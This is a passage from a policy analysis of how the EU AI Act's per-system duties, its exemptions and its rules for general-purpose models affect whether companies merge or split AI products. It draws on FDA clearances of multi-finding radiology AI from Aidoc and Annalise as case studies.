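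The 2026 amendment supports a further argument for BSA's position, though BSA does not use it. The amendment bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended to generate such images. A separate clause covers systems for which such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, if the provider has not put adequate safeguards in place. Legislators therefore wrote a specific clause when they wanted to regulate what a system can do, and the rules for listed high-risk uses contain no such clause. A court might side with the Commission if the provider's marketing shows teachers marking essays, and with BSA if the provider has said nothing about schools.

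Yew and colleagues also describe an opposite incentive, for providers to define their systems' intended uses too narrowly. A customer who puts a system to a new high-risk use can take over the provider's duties, so a company might build a broad product and describe it as a narrow one. Counting products by their official descriptions would then miss some of the consolidation.

### Splitting a system into exempt parts

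Article 6(3) rewards the opposite of merging. A system with a listed use escapes the high-risk category if it is intended for any one of these:

- a narrow procedural task, such as turning free text into structured data or spotting duplicates
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished, such as polishing a drafted text
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as a teacher's inconsistent grading, without replacing or influencing the human judgement unless a person properly reviews it
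- preparing for an assessment, for instance by indexing or searching documents

The exemption does not cover regulated products or any system that profiles people. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. In the European Commission's recruitment example, a tool that looks for departures from a company's past hiring decisions could normally qualify, but it loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, because that is profiling. The Commission would also refuse to treat scoring or ranking as a narrow procedural task.

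Before selling an exempt system, the provider still has to document its intended purpose, why it falls under a listed use, which condition exempts it, and why it does not profile anyone. The provider also has to register the system in the EU database. The 2026 amendment kept this registration but removed two items from the required information, and the European Union described the registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". This should still be much less work than preparing the file for a high-risk system.

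The exemption therefore gives a company a reason to keep its minor tools out of a bigger product. If it merges a document sorter with a tool that ranks people, the sorter loses its exemption. A company might also split a high-risk system into clerical steps that each look exempt.

The Commission wants to stop companies from splitting systems to gain exemptions. Paragraph 75 of the draft counts several AI systems as one for classification if they form part of a more complex system and their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. A part of such a system cannot claim an exemption it would have had alone, and paragraph 90 repeats this for narrow procedural tasks. The same applies to AI agents that coordinate through linked actions. Paragraph 76 makes an exception for parts that are genuinely separable and do not contribute to outputs that materially influence the individual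 case. The law firms Freshfields and Gowling WLG both read the draft as ruling out modular design as a way to avoid the rules, so companies are probably already hearing this from their advisers.

BSA objects to this rule too. It fears that if another company built a small firm's duplicate finder into a hiring product, the small firm would have high-risk duties because of a decision it did not make and could not control. In BSA's view, the Act already places responsibility on the company that puts a low-risk system to a high-risk use. BSA also finds "genuinely separable" too vague to apply, and warns that the idea of material influence could extend to a whole business process.

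The objection is a fair reading of the text. Under paragraph 90, a component in a complex system is still high-risk itself, with no exception for components from another company. The Commission may not intend this. The amended Act requires a component supplier and the provider of the finished high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and help the provider needs, which implies that the duties rest mainly with the provider. If the final guidelines leave the matter open, large vendors might prefer to build minor components themselves, since small suppliers would be wary of selling to them. That would be a different kind of consolidation, though this is only a guess so far.

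BSA's argument about suppliers is irrelevant to a company that makes all the parts itself, because that company controls the whole design and can choose whether to merge or split its systems.

### One hiring product, three designs

Suppose a company's hiring software does five tasks. It turns CVs into a standard format, finds duplicate applications, files each application under the right vacancy, ranks the applicants, and scores their written interview answers. The company could sell this software as five separate tools, one merged assistant, or a chain of small components that pass their results along.

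If the company sells five separate tools and customers use them independently, the ranker and the answer scorer are high-risk. Both evaluate individual applicants, so no exemption is available. The other three do clerical work and probably qualify for the exemption for narrow procedural tasks. The company has to prepare two high-risk files and three short written assessments, and enter all five tools in the database.

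The merged assistant counts as one system. Because it ranks and scores people, the whole system is high-risk, and the three clerical functions lose their exemption. The company has to prepare only one file, but it must cover all five functions.

In the chain, the company also splits the ranker into three components. One picks out skills, another adds up years of experience, and a third counts how many of the advert's requirements each applicant meets. The recruiter's screen then lists applicants by that count. With the other four functions, that makes seven components. If each counted as a separate system, the company could try to claim exemptions for all of them except the answer scorer. The claim for the third step would be weak, since counting matches is a way of evaluating applicants. But the company makes the first assessment itself, so the claim might go unchallenged for a while. Under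 the Commission's draft, the seven components are one high-risk system because together they produce the ranking.

| Design | Systems counted | High-risk files | Exemption assessments | Database entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate tools | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| One merged assistant | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Chain of seven components, under the draft | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Same chain, if each component counted alone and every exemption claim succeeded | 7 | 1 | 6 | 7 |

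Merging the two high-risk tools and leaving the three clerical ones separate is probably the cheapest design, though the table omits it. At the invented prices used earlier (€30,000 per file and €1,000 per pair test), it would cost €31,000, compared with €60,000 for separate tools and €40,000 for the full assistant. The full assistant would also require testing three functions that had been exempt. The Act's way of counting thus favours merging high-risk tools with each other and keeping other tools separate.

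That design may be hard to maintain, because customers will want the CV reader to pass its output to the ranker. If the reader misses an applicant's diploma, the ranker may put her near the bottom. The reader's output therefore influences the decision, and under paragraph 76 the reader would no longer be exempt. A duplicate finder that runs on its own is more likely to stay exempt.

The draft would count the chain of seven small connected models as one system, which fits the earlier point that a company can merge products without a general-purpose model. But the draft covers only classification, and separate guidelines on the requirements are still to come, so it is an inference that the chain would need only a single file.

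### One file for several purposes

A merged product could also combine uses from different parts of the list, such as hiring and credit, and the Act's wording suggests that one file can cover both. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act, defines a conformity assessment in terms of "a high-risk AI system", so the assessment applies to the system and not to each use. The European Commission also writes about systems with multiple purposes without suggesting that each purpose needs its own assessment.

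A system can be high-risk by both routes, for example if it is part of a regulated product and also has a listed use. Under the 2026 amendment, the provider then follows only one assessment procedure, the one in the law for that product.

The Act defines the performance of a system as its ability "to achieve its intended purpose", so the provider of a system with two purposes still needs evidence that it does each of them well. This supports the earlier assumption that merging does not save on per-use costs. It is less clear how strictly authorities will apply the definition. By October 2026 only one of the Act's harmonised standards had come out, according to the European Parliament's research service, and it covers quality management, which is mostly a firm-level duty.

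Combining purposes can also subject the whole product to a stricter procedure. Of the listed uses, only biometrics can currently require an outside assessor. If the hiring company added facial recognition for visitors, an outside assessor might have to review the entire assistant.

The amendment lets smaller companies provide their technical documentation in a simplified form, which outside assessors must accept. If this makes each file cheaper, these companies save somewhat less by sharing one file across systems.

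The timing of a merger also affects the cost. Under the Act, a change to a system already on sale is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Adding credit checks to a hiring assistant would alter its purpose, so the company would have to reassess the product unless the first assessment had covered the addition. A company that expects to add functions later therefore has a reason to include them in the first assessment, though it would presumably need evidence that they work before it could sell them.

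## Many regulated products built on one shared model

A company can also keep its products separate and run them all on one model. Each product still needs its own compliance file, so per-system duties give the company less reason to share a model than to merge its products.

### What the company writes only once

When a company builds several tools on one shared model, it pays only once for the part of the compliance file that covers the model. Suppose compliance costs s per system, of which w is for that part. With n tools on n different models, the company pays ns. With one shared model, it pays w + n(s − w), which saves (n − 1)w. Merging the tools into one product saves (n − 1)s, minus the cost of testing a broader system.

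At the invented prices used earlier (€30,000 per file and €1,000 per pair test), suppose a third of each file, €10,000, is about the model. Compliance for four high-risk tools then costs €120,000 if each runs on its own model, €90,000 if they share one model, and €36,000 if they are merged into a single product. A company can also combine merging and sharing. If it merges twenty high-risk tools into three medium-sized systems, compliance costs €147,000, or €127,000 if all three run on the same model.

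Sharing a model also makes upkeep harder. If the supplier retires the model, the company has to move all its products to a new one at about the same time and may have to reopen every product's compliance file. A company with separate models can replace them one by one.

### Duties on the model

If the company licenses a general-purpose model, it does not have to write the whole description of the model itself, because the supplier has to provide much of it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists what the EU AI Act requires of the model's provider:

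- technical documentation, which the AI Office (the part of the Commission that enforces these duties) can request
- information for companies that build systems on the model
- a policy for complying with copyright law
- a public summary of the training content
- a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere

The information for companies building on the model has to cover its intended tasks and acceptable uses, its architecture, its input and output formats, instructions for integrating it, and the type and origin of the training data. This should cover much of the model part of a file. The information won't normally include evidence that the model ranks older applicants fairly, so the company still has to test for that.

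Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from both kinds of documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. A company that chooses a free model to save on licence fees may therefore have to write more of the description itself.

These duties cover more than the largest models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a rule of thumb that a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, or basic arithmetic steps) and can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data takes about that much computation. By July 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose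 AI model or not*.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

A narrow model stays outside these rules even if its training used a lot of computing power. One of the European Commission's examples is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech. It nominally meets the test because it generates text, but it is not general-purpose. The retail company's twenty original small models would almost certainly carry no model duties. If the company replaced them with a general-purpose model of its own, it would take on the full set of those duties, on top of the files for its high-risk products. The Act's model duties therefore give a company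 some reason to keep its narrow models or license a general one rather than build one.

For companies that do train general-purpose models, the Commission's way of counting models favours sharing one model across products. A provider must produce documentation and a training summary for each model, though one copyright policy can cover all of them. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of the same model. A provider could therefore adapt one base model into versions for CVs, shifts and credit and keep one set of documentation up to date, whereas it would need three sets if it trained three general-purpose models from scratch.

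### When a customer takes on a provider's duties

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it changes the model significantly. The guidelines measure this by the computing power used for fine-tuning, and set the threshold at a third of the amount used for the original training.

Few companies will come near that threshold. Training compute is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of data, so a company that keeps the model the same size would cross it only by training on more than a third as much data as the original developer used. If the developer used nine trillion words, the company would need more than three trillion, while a million CVs of a thousand words each would provide only one billion.

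If the supplier does not disclose how much compute it used to train the original model, and the customer cannot estimate it, the Commission sets the limit on changes at a third of the legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for a model without systemic risk. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a customer who knows that figure can use up to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on changes, sixty times as much as a customer who cannot find or estimate it.

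A company that does cross the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model posed systemic risk, the company must also assess and reduce that risk. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

Article 25 of the Act has a separate test for systems, and computing power plays no part in it. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one that is already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. Distributors, importers and deployers can all take on duties this way, as Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) points out. A supermarket chain that started ranking job applicants with a general office assistant could become the provider of a high-risk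 system without training anything. (Under the draft classification guidelines, the assistant might already have been high-risk if its maker had not excluded such uses.)

The chain would then need information that only the assistant's maker has. Once the duties for listed uses start in December 2027, the 2026 amendment will require the maker to supply documentation, details of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the maker can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that no one may turn its system into a high-risk one. Makers of general assistants have a strong incentive to do so, and customers who cannot get the information will probably buy a purpose-built hiring tool instead.

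A software company that builds such a tool on a licensed model is in a better position, because the model's supplier must agree in writing what help it will give. The European Union gave suppliers no similar way to avoid this duty, and its exemption for free, open-source components does not cover general-purpose models. This makes it easier to keep several regulated products on someone else's model, if the supplier is willing to sell for high-risk uses.

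### An early estimate of the cost

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (December 2023) estimated that compliance would add between 0.07 and 1.34 percent to the investment needed for a large model. The estimate was based on the European Parliament's draft Article 28b, the strictest version then under negotiation, which required outside experts and a quality management system for every such model. The final Act requires less for models without systemic risk, so the estimate is now mainly of historical interest.

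| | Model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP | Model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| External evaluations | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total compliance cost | €823,662 | €1,414,243 |
| Investment in the model | About €61 million | About €2 billion |

The percentages are low partly because the investment includes buying the chips and a year's pay for the staff, at €41 million. A developer that rented its computing power would invest less, so compliance would be a larger share of its investment. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, which gave it a reason to prefer a low estimate, but it chose some assumptions that raised the estimate, such as San Francisco salaries.

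The absolute amounts are more relevant to model sharing. The larger model needs about 33 times the investment but less than twice the compliance work, so this kind of cost is smallest relative to investment for the biggest developers. The cost per product also falls quickly as more products share a model. If a hundred high-risk products shared the smaller model, its compliance cost would be about €8,200 per product. With a thousand products, it would be about €820.

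### One supervisor for both layers

The 2026 amendment also made the AI Office the only supervisor of an AI system built on a general-purpose model if the same provider, or companies in the same group, developed both. The European Commission said it proposed centralising oversight to "reduce governance fragmentation" for developers. A provider selling across the EU would deal with one authority instead of possibly dealing with authorities in 27 countries.

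Under exceptions in the final text, national or sectoral authorities remain responsible for AI in critical infrastructure, the administration of justice and regulated products such as medical devices, and for certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. They also remain responsible for customers outside the provider's group who use a system.

Suppose that OpenAI sold a hiring tool in the EU, and the retail software company sold a competing one built on OpenAI's model. The AI Office would supervise OpenAI's model and its hiring tool. It would supervise only the model inside the retail company's tool, and national authorities would supervise the tool itself. For the retail company's four high-risk products, the position depends on where the model comes from:

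| Source of the model | Who has the model duties | Files | Supervisor of the products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company trains four narrow models | Nobody | 4 | National authorities |
| Company licenses a general-purpose model, with at most light fine-tuning | The supplier | 4 | National authorities |
| Company retrains a licensed model with over a third of its original compute | The company, for its changes | 4 | Probably the AI Office |
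| Company trains its own general-purpose model | The company | 4 | The AI Office |

The new arrangement gives a procedural advantage to firms that own both the model and the product built on it. These firms get one interpretation of the rules, whereas a rival using a licensed model could be told in Spain that its document sorter is exempt and in Poland that it isn't. They also have one place to report serious incidents, and they may get access to an EU-level sandbox, a supervised environment for testing new systems, which the AI Office can set up for systems it supervises.

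A firm that owns both the model and the products built on it needs as many files as its rival, and must also meet the duties that apply to the model. The AI Office supervises such a firm and can inspect its premises, order access to its systems, impose fines and add penalties for each day of delay. If the Office finds a breach, it can recover the full cost of its supervision from the firm. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months.

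The advantage is therefore probably modest, and greatest for firms that sell in many countries. Nobody seems to have estimated its value. It gives companies a reason to own a general-purpose model or join a group that has one, but not to merge their products, since four separate tools qualify just as well as one.

### Safety work at each layer

Splitting duties between the model's maker and the company that builds the product can also change how much safety work each of them does. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari study this in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, using a game with two companies. A generalist makes the model and a specialist turns it into a product. In the simplest version, safety is the only thing they invest in:

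1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the specialist, the generalist or both.
2. The companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The generalist brings the model to a safety level x.
4. The specialist raises it to a final level y.
5. The product earns revenue in proportion to y. If either company has pulled out, both get nothing.

Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. Suppose that revenue is 4 per unit of final safety, that the companies split it equally, and that both cost coefficients are 1. Their profits are then

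generalist: 2y − x²

specialist: 2y − (y − x)².

The specialist moves last. Each extra unit of safety earns it 2, and the marginal cost of adding safety reaches 2 after one unit, so it always chooses y = x + 1. The generalist can predict this, so it maximizes its profit, 2(x + 1) − x², by choosing x = 1. Final safety is 2, and each company earns 4 − 1 = 3.

Suppose the regulator requires a final safety level of at least 1.8 and puts this duty on the specialist alone. Safety falls from 2 to 1.8, because the generalist can now do nothing and leave the specialist to reach 1.8 by itself. The specialist pays 1.8² = 3.24 and receives 3.6, so it stays in business with a profit of 0.36. The generalist receives 3.6 at no cost, which is more than the 3 it earned before.

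With these numbers, any minimum between 1.5 and 2 backfires. Below 1.5, the generalist earns more by investing as before, and above 2, the rule requires more safety than the companies would have chosen without it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari prove that for every fixed split that gives both companies a share, some minimum just below the unregulated level backfires.

A strict rule for the specialist alone does raise safety, but at the specialist's expense. If the minimum is 3, the generalist invests just enough to stop the specialist from pulling out. Rules for both companies can do better:

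| Minimum safety level | Generalist's level | Final safety | Generalist earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.8 for the specialist | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 3 for the specialist | 0.55 | 3 | 5.70 | 0 |
| 2 for the generalist and 4 for the specialist | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The last row rescales an example from the paper, in which two safety minimums double safety and leave both companies richer. Without rules, each company bears the full cost of its safety work but gets only half the extra revenue, so both do too little. They could promise each other to do more, but the specialist would gain by breaking its promise once the generalist had invested. The rules make the promises credible, which may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

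Under the same formulas, a single owner of both layers would keep all the revenue, choose x = 2 and y = 4 without any rule, and earn 8. Two separate companies together earn 6 without rules, 3.96 under the weak rule for the specialist, and 8 under the rules for both. Combining the companies therefore adds 2 without rules, about 4 under the weak rule, and nothing when both have suitable minimums. In this game, a weak rule aimed only at product makers gives them and model makers a stronger reason to merge with each other.

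Much of that effect depends on the fixed split. Under one of the paper's bargaining rules, the companies instead choose the split that maximises their joint profit. With a minimum of 1.8, the generalist would then take about 89 percent of the revenue and invest 0.9. The joint profit would be 5.58, all of it going to the generalist, and the gain from combining the companies would be about 2.4. Safety would still fall to 1.8.

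It is uncertain how closely the EU's rules resemble the weak rule. For a hiring tool built on a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, the safety requirements fall mostly on the product maker, since the model's provider owes little beyond documentation and copyright compliance. But a supplier with thousands of customers may not want to cut its safety work just because some of them are regulated. In the paper's example with one generalist and three specialists, a minimum for the specialists alone lowers safety in two of the three products. The game also assumes that safer products earn more, which is more plausible for a medical tool than for one that ranks job applicants for an employer.

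The game models safety effort but not the number of systems, so it cannot show whether a specialist with several products would merge them. It also leaves out fixed costs per product, such as the cost of a compliance file. Adding such a cost would matter most under the weak rule, where the specialist has only 0.36 left to cover it. If the cost exceeded 0.36, the specialist would withdraw the product unless the generalist took on some of the safety work again.

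## Medical imaging AI: from single-finding tools to one device for many findings

Companies that make AI for reading medical scans have long needed approval for each product and each stated use. Their product ranges are the closest thing to a test of whether such rules lead companies to merge narrow tools, and the results are mixed. The Israeli company Aidoc recently got eleven uses approved at once. An Australian competitor sells a chest X-ray tool that looks for 124 findings in Europe but only a handful in the United States.

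### How the FDA clears imaging software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most of this software through a procedure called 510(k). The maker states the intended use, including each finding the software is meant to detect. A finding is something visible on a scan, such as a broken rib or a collapsed lung. The maker then picks a similar device already on the market, called the predicate, and shows that its product is "substantially equivalent". The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions.

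The evidence required depends on what the software does with a finding. Triage software only alerts staff to an urgent scan so that a radiologist reads it sooner, and its maker can usually test it without involving doctors. Software that helps detect or diagnose disease often needs a reader study, in which doctors read scans with and without its help. Dreyer, chief science officer of the American College of Radiology's Data Science Institute, estimated the cost and duration of both kinds of testing in *Narrow vs Generative AI* (2024), a presentation to an FDA committee. He estimated that testing software on its own takes hundreds of thousands of dollars and some months, while reader studies take millions of dollars and years.

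Since October 2002, device makers have paid a fee for each submission, however many findings it covers, which gives them a reason to combine findings. In *Bundling Multiple Devices or Multiple Indications in a Single Submission* (2007), the FDA tells applicants not to combine devices inappropriately to avoid fees, and tells its own staff not to split submissions to collect more fees. A maker may usually combine related uses if they rely on similar data and one review group can do most of the review. The FDA's example is a spinal implant for fractures, scoliosis and tumours. A use that the agency has never cleared may need its own submission, and uses in different medical specialties should have separate ones.

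Combining uses does not lower the standard of proof, because each one must still meet the legal requirements. For triage software, the costs plausibly split like this:

| | Once per submission | Again for each finding |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | The user fee | |
| Paperwork | Software description, comparison with the predicate, cybersecurity | Why the finding is urgent |
| Testing | Study design, agreements with hospitals | Scans with and without the finding, correct answers, accuracy results |
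| Review | The wait for a decision | Questions about the results |

The costs in the right-hand column are probably much larger. A notice on the FDA's form for stating a device's uses gives an average of 79 hours for paperwork, though that figure may not cover the whole submission. Even ten times that would be small compared with Dreyer's figures for testing. Testing problems also delay submissions. Carey writes in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency had put on hold every submission it eventually cleared in one category of detection or diagnosis software over several years, each time partly because of problems with the test methods or results.

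### Aidoc's eleven findings

Aidoc had 34 submissions cleared between 2018 and 2026, according to *K252970 BriefCase-Triage*, a third-party copy of FDA data. Many of its tools look for a single finding, such as a brain aneurysm or a tear in the wall of the aorta (aortic dissection). Some findings took more than one submission. For example, Aidoc got its aortic dissection tool cleared again in 2025 after changing how it trained the algorithm.

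On 7 January 2026 the FDA cleared an Aidoc device that checks CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis for eleven urgent conditions, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction, spleen injuries and pelvic fractures. The device runs on CARE, a foundation model for medical images that Aidoc built and fine-tunes for particular findings. The review took 112 days. An earlier submission from the Australian competitor covered two findings and took 249 days, according to Innolitics, so covering more findings does not necessarily make the review longer.

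Aidoc had to provide evidence for each finding separately. It assembled 280 scans per finding, and three senior radiologists determined which scans showed the condition; about half did. For every finding, the software had to score above 0.95 on a measure of how well it separates scans with the condition from scans without it, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It passed for all eleven findings, according to the summary that Aidoc wrote and the FDA (2026) published. Sensitivity, the share of scans with a condition that the software flags, averaged 97 percent and ranged from 94 percent for kidney stones to 99.3 percent for spleen injuries. Specificity, the share of scans without the condition that it does not flag, averaged 98 percent and ranged from 95.7 to 99.3 percent.

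The summaries for four of Aidoc's devices show how the amount of evidence changed:

| Aidoc device | Findings | Different scans tested | Scans per finding | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aortic dissection, 2025 | 1 | 509 | 509 | 92.7% | 92.8% |
| Brain aneurysm, 2025 | 1 | 544 | 544 | 87.8% | 91.6% |
| Body CT, January 2026 | 11 | 1,769 | 161 | 94.0–99.3% | 95.7–99.3% |
| Further CT findings, March 2026 | 4 | 772 | 193 | 94.8–97.8% | 95.9–99.3% |

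Aidoc needed only 1,769 scans, rather than the 3,080 in eleven separate sets of 280, because the same scan could count towards several findings. For example, a scan of a patient with a broken pelvis can presumably also serve as a negative case for appendicitis. The merging condition set out earlier uses a fixed cost of evidence for each use. Here that cost seems to have fallen, which makes merging more attractive than the formula implies.

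Some of that saving may not come from merging. Aidoc could perhaps have reused the same scans in eleven separate submissions, and a more accurate tool needs fewer scans to show that it meets a given performance threshold. Sharing test data also depends on the findings appearing on the same kind of scan. A company that merged a CV screener with a credit checker would have no test data to share.

Aidoc sells one product that combines the eleven new findings with three that the FDA had already cleared (Aidoc, 2026). The eleven took one submission. If each of the other three had its own, as was usual for Aidoc, all fourteen took at least four submissions. Hospitals therefore get a single workflow for what the FDA still lists as several devices.

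Aidoc still needed another FDA clearance to add findings after January. To cover collapsed lungs, fluid around the heart, large aortic aneurysms and shoulder injuries, it filed a new submission with 280 scans for each finding, which the FDA cleared in March. These four findings also run on a foundation model, as does the aortic dissection tool, which has its own clearance. Aidoc is therefore merging some devices while still sharing a model between others that are cleared separately.

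### False alarms when a device looks for many things

A tool that checks every scan for eleven conditions has eleven chances to be wrong. Suppose that eleven separate tools each had the aortic dissection tool's specificity of 92.8 percent, and that their errors were independent. A patient with none of the conditions would then have a 56 percent chance of setting off at least one false alarm. Radiologists would soon ignore the alerts. With the specificities that Aidoc reported for the merged device, the chance is about 24 percent, which is still high. (The true figure could be lower, because errors on the same scan probably overlap.)

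When Aidoc filed the submission, its chief executive, Elad Walach, made the same point in the company's announcement: "Accuracy that works for one finding won't hold for many." Aidoc seems to have needed a more accurate model to cover many findings, and the earlier arithmetic left out the cost of that extra accuracy. It assumed that a company would have to test pairs of functions against each other, but the published summary gives results only for individual findings, with no pair tests and no overall false-alarm rate.

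Aidoc claims that the device produces roughly a tenth as many false alerts as the best single-condition products. The company doesn't name those products, and the FDA summary contains no such comparison. At the default setting, the device wrongly flags 2.4 percent of negative cases on average, a third of the 7.2 percent rate for Aidoc's own aortic dissection tool.

The default setting also catches more disease, though, so this comparison is a little unfair to the new device. Aidoc tested four other settings for each finding. At the strictest, the device catches 92 percent of cases on average, about as many as the aortic dissection tool, and wrongly flags 0.3 percent of negatives. That would cut false alarms more than twentyfold, but the estimate rests on five false alarms among 1,496 negative cases, and the conditions are different. Both numbers are therefore rough, though a tenfold cut looks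 plausible.

### 124 findings abroad and a handful in the United States

Annalise.ai, a joint venture between the Australian companies Harrison.ai and I-MED, launched a chest X-ray tool in July 2021 that detects 124 findings. The next broadest product detected 75, according to InnovationAus, and most detected fewer than 15. AuntMinnie's *Annalise.ai software gets nod in Europe, Singapore* reports that Annalise's head CT tool detects up to 130 findings and that both tools had clearance in Europe and Singapore.

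In the United States, the company got clearance for a few findings at a time. Its first clearance, in February 2022, covered only collapsed lungs. When it launched a separate product for the US market, it had clearance for five findings on chest X-rays and seven on head CT. By 2026, it had nine clearances covering thirteen findings, according to Harrison.ai's *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* (2026). Abroad, the two tools cover up to 254 findings.

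Annalise averaged fewer than one and a half findings per submission. If the number of submissions were the main cost, it should have put as many findings as it could into each one. The cost of evidence is a better explanation. At 280 scans per finding, testing all 124 chest X-ray findings would need 34,720 scan-and-answer pairs. Even if Annalise reused scans as efficiently as Aidoc did, it would need about 20,000 different scans, with enough examples of each rare condition. Annalise was able to avoid this by selling a narrower product.

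So the FDA's way of approving uses seems to have made the product narrower, contrary to the consolidation hypothesis. Most of the cost was per finding, which gave the company good reason to leave findings out. Harrison.ai says that makers remove findings from their products in response to FDA feedback, and that the agency does not systematically track this.

Harrison.ai has an obvious interest in saying so. In October 2025 it petitioned the FDA to let companies that already had a clearance add similar products without a new submission, if they monitored those products after sale. The FDA refused in April 2026. It argued that one clearance doesn't show that a company can do the work properly for the next finding, which may need different medical expertise, data and ways of establishing the right answer. Most of the public comments also opposed the petition, according to Carey.

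But Dreyer also reported the gap between the two product ranges. He counted 3,581 findings that AI could in principle detect across all kinds of imaging, and found US products for 42 of them, about 1 percent. For chest X-rays, he found products for 7 of 220 findings. He told the FDA's committee that the same companies' products fully cover chest X-rays in the UK, the EU and Asia.

It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from the unit the FDA approves and how much from how strict it is. A regulator that approved whole products but demanded reader studies for everything could produce a similar gap. Money also matters. Dreyer noted that the United States had fewer than five billing codes for such AI and that commercial insurers did not cover it, so the revenue from an extra finding may not cover the cost of testing it. The products also differ in function, since Annalise's tool shows doctors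 abroad what it found and where, while the US version sorts the queue.

### Why Aidoc merged

There is no sign yet that single-finding devices are disappearing. Aidoc submitted its single-finding tools for aortic dissection and brain aneurysms in 2025, the same year it filed for the eleven. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices that year, by Carey's count, but that total does not separate broad devices from narrow ones and includes many that don't detect disease at all. Nobody seems to have published a count by number of findings.

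The timing counts against compliance costs as the main cause of Aidoc's merger. The fee per submission dates from 2002 and the guidance on combining uses from 2003, so the company had the same incentive throughout the years in which it filed findings one by one. What changed was the technology. RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, wrote in its comment on the petition that modern foundation models can do a wide range of tasks with little training for each. Aidoc gives CARE the credit as well, and its announcement doesn't mention the cost of submissions. (Few companies would boast to hospitals about saving on regulatory fees.)

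The low cost of covering many findings cannot fully explain the move to broad devices, because Annalise's tool already covered 124 findings in 2021. To build it, 145 radiologists made more than 280 million annotations by hand on some 782,000 X-ray studies, according to Harrison.ai's *Chest X-ray* page. Foundation models probably let many companies build tools this broad, not just well-funded ones.

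Hospitals also want fewer separate tools. Heidi Beilis, a chief medical officer at the US health system WellSpan, said in Aidoc's announcement that her organisation had integrated "numerous AI tools" and that bringing conditions into one workflow was a fundamental shift. Harrison.ai advertises its chest X-ray tool as a way to avoid using separate products for different findings. This is good evidence of demand for a single workflow, but it does not explain why Aidoc made a single submission. Aidoc could have met the same demand by combining fourteen separately cleared tools on one screen, as it did with existing clearances for three of the findings.

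Most likely, foundation models made it cheap to build tools for many findings at once, hospitals wanted those findings together, and submitting them together saved on fees, paperwork and scans. If so, the submission rules affected how Aidoc packaged its findings more than how many it built. Aidoc's case does support two steps in the argument for consolidation, since merging reduced the number of submissions and the added testing looks manageable. It is much weaker evidence that companies merge findings because doing so saves on submissions.

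### From a list of findings to a chat model

Aidoc's device is broad only by the standards of medical imaging. It checks for a fixed list of conditions, its algorithm does not change after clearance, and it produces only an alert with a preview image. These limits made it possible to test every use. A general chat model could not be tested this way, because nobody could collect 280 examples of each of its uses.

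Chat models can also reach patients without clearance because, as Dreyer pointed out, the FDA's rules don't cover consumer AI if its maker makes no medical claims for it. A patient can upload an X-ray to a chatbot, ask what is wrong, and may well get an answer. Aidoc can't avoid clearance this way, because hospitals buy its software for a stated medical purpose. Regardless of the number of submissions involved, the exemption gives developers an incentive to avoid medical claims, much as the EU AI Act gives them one to present a high-risk tool as a general one.

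The next test may come from software Aidoc is developing to draft a radiologist's whole report. Such a report could mention almost anything on a scan, and Dreyer's chart lists 828 possible findings for CT alone. At 280 scans per finding, testing them all separately would take nearly 232,000 scans. He proposed that hospitals instead check the software on their own patients before relying on it and keep monitoring it afterwards. If the FDA accepted that in place of separate proof for every finding, much of the cost would depend on the number of products and hospitals. A company would then save far more by replacing its narrow tools with a single broad tool than Aidoc could in January.

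## What other rules charged per unit have done to product ranges

Companies in several industries, including medical imaging, need approval for each product. China's rules for generative AI, US security checks on cloud services, aircraft certification and the EU's law on medical devices all impose costs per unit of some kind. By contrast, most of the costs of the EU's data protection law fall once per company. Documented cases of companies merging products to save on approvals are rare. More often, companies built on something already approved, kept an old approval in force, or stopped selling.

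### China's shorter route for apps on filed models

China's rules are the closest comparison because they cover generative AI and treat products built on previously filed models differently. They apply to generative services offered to the public that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A company that offers such a service on a new model must file with the national internet regulator. If its product directly calls an already filed model, the company registers with the regulator's local office instead.

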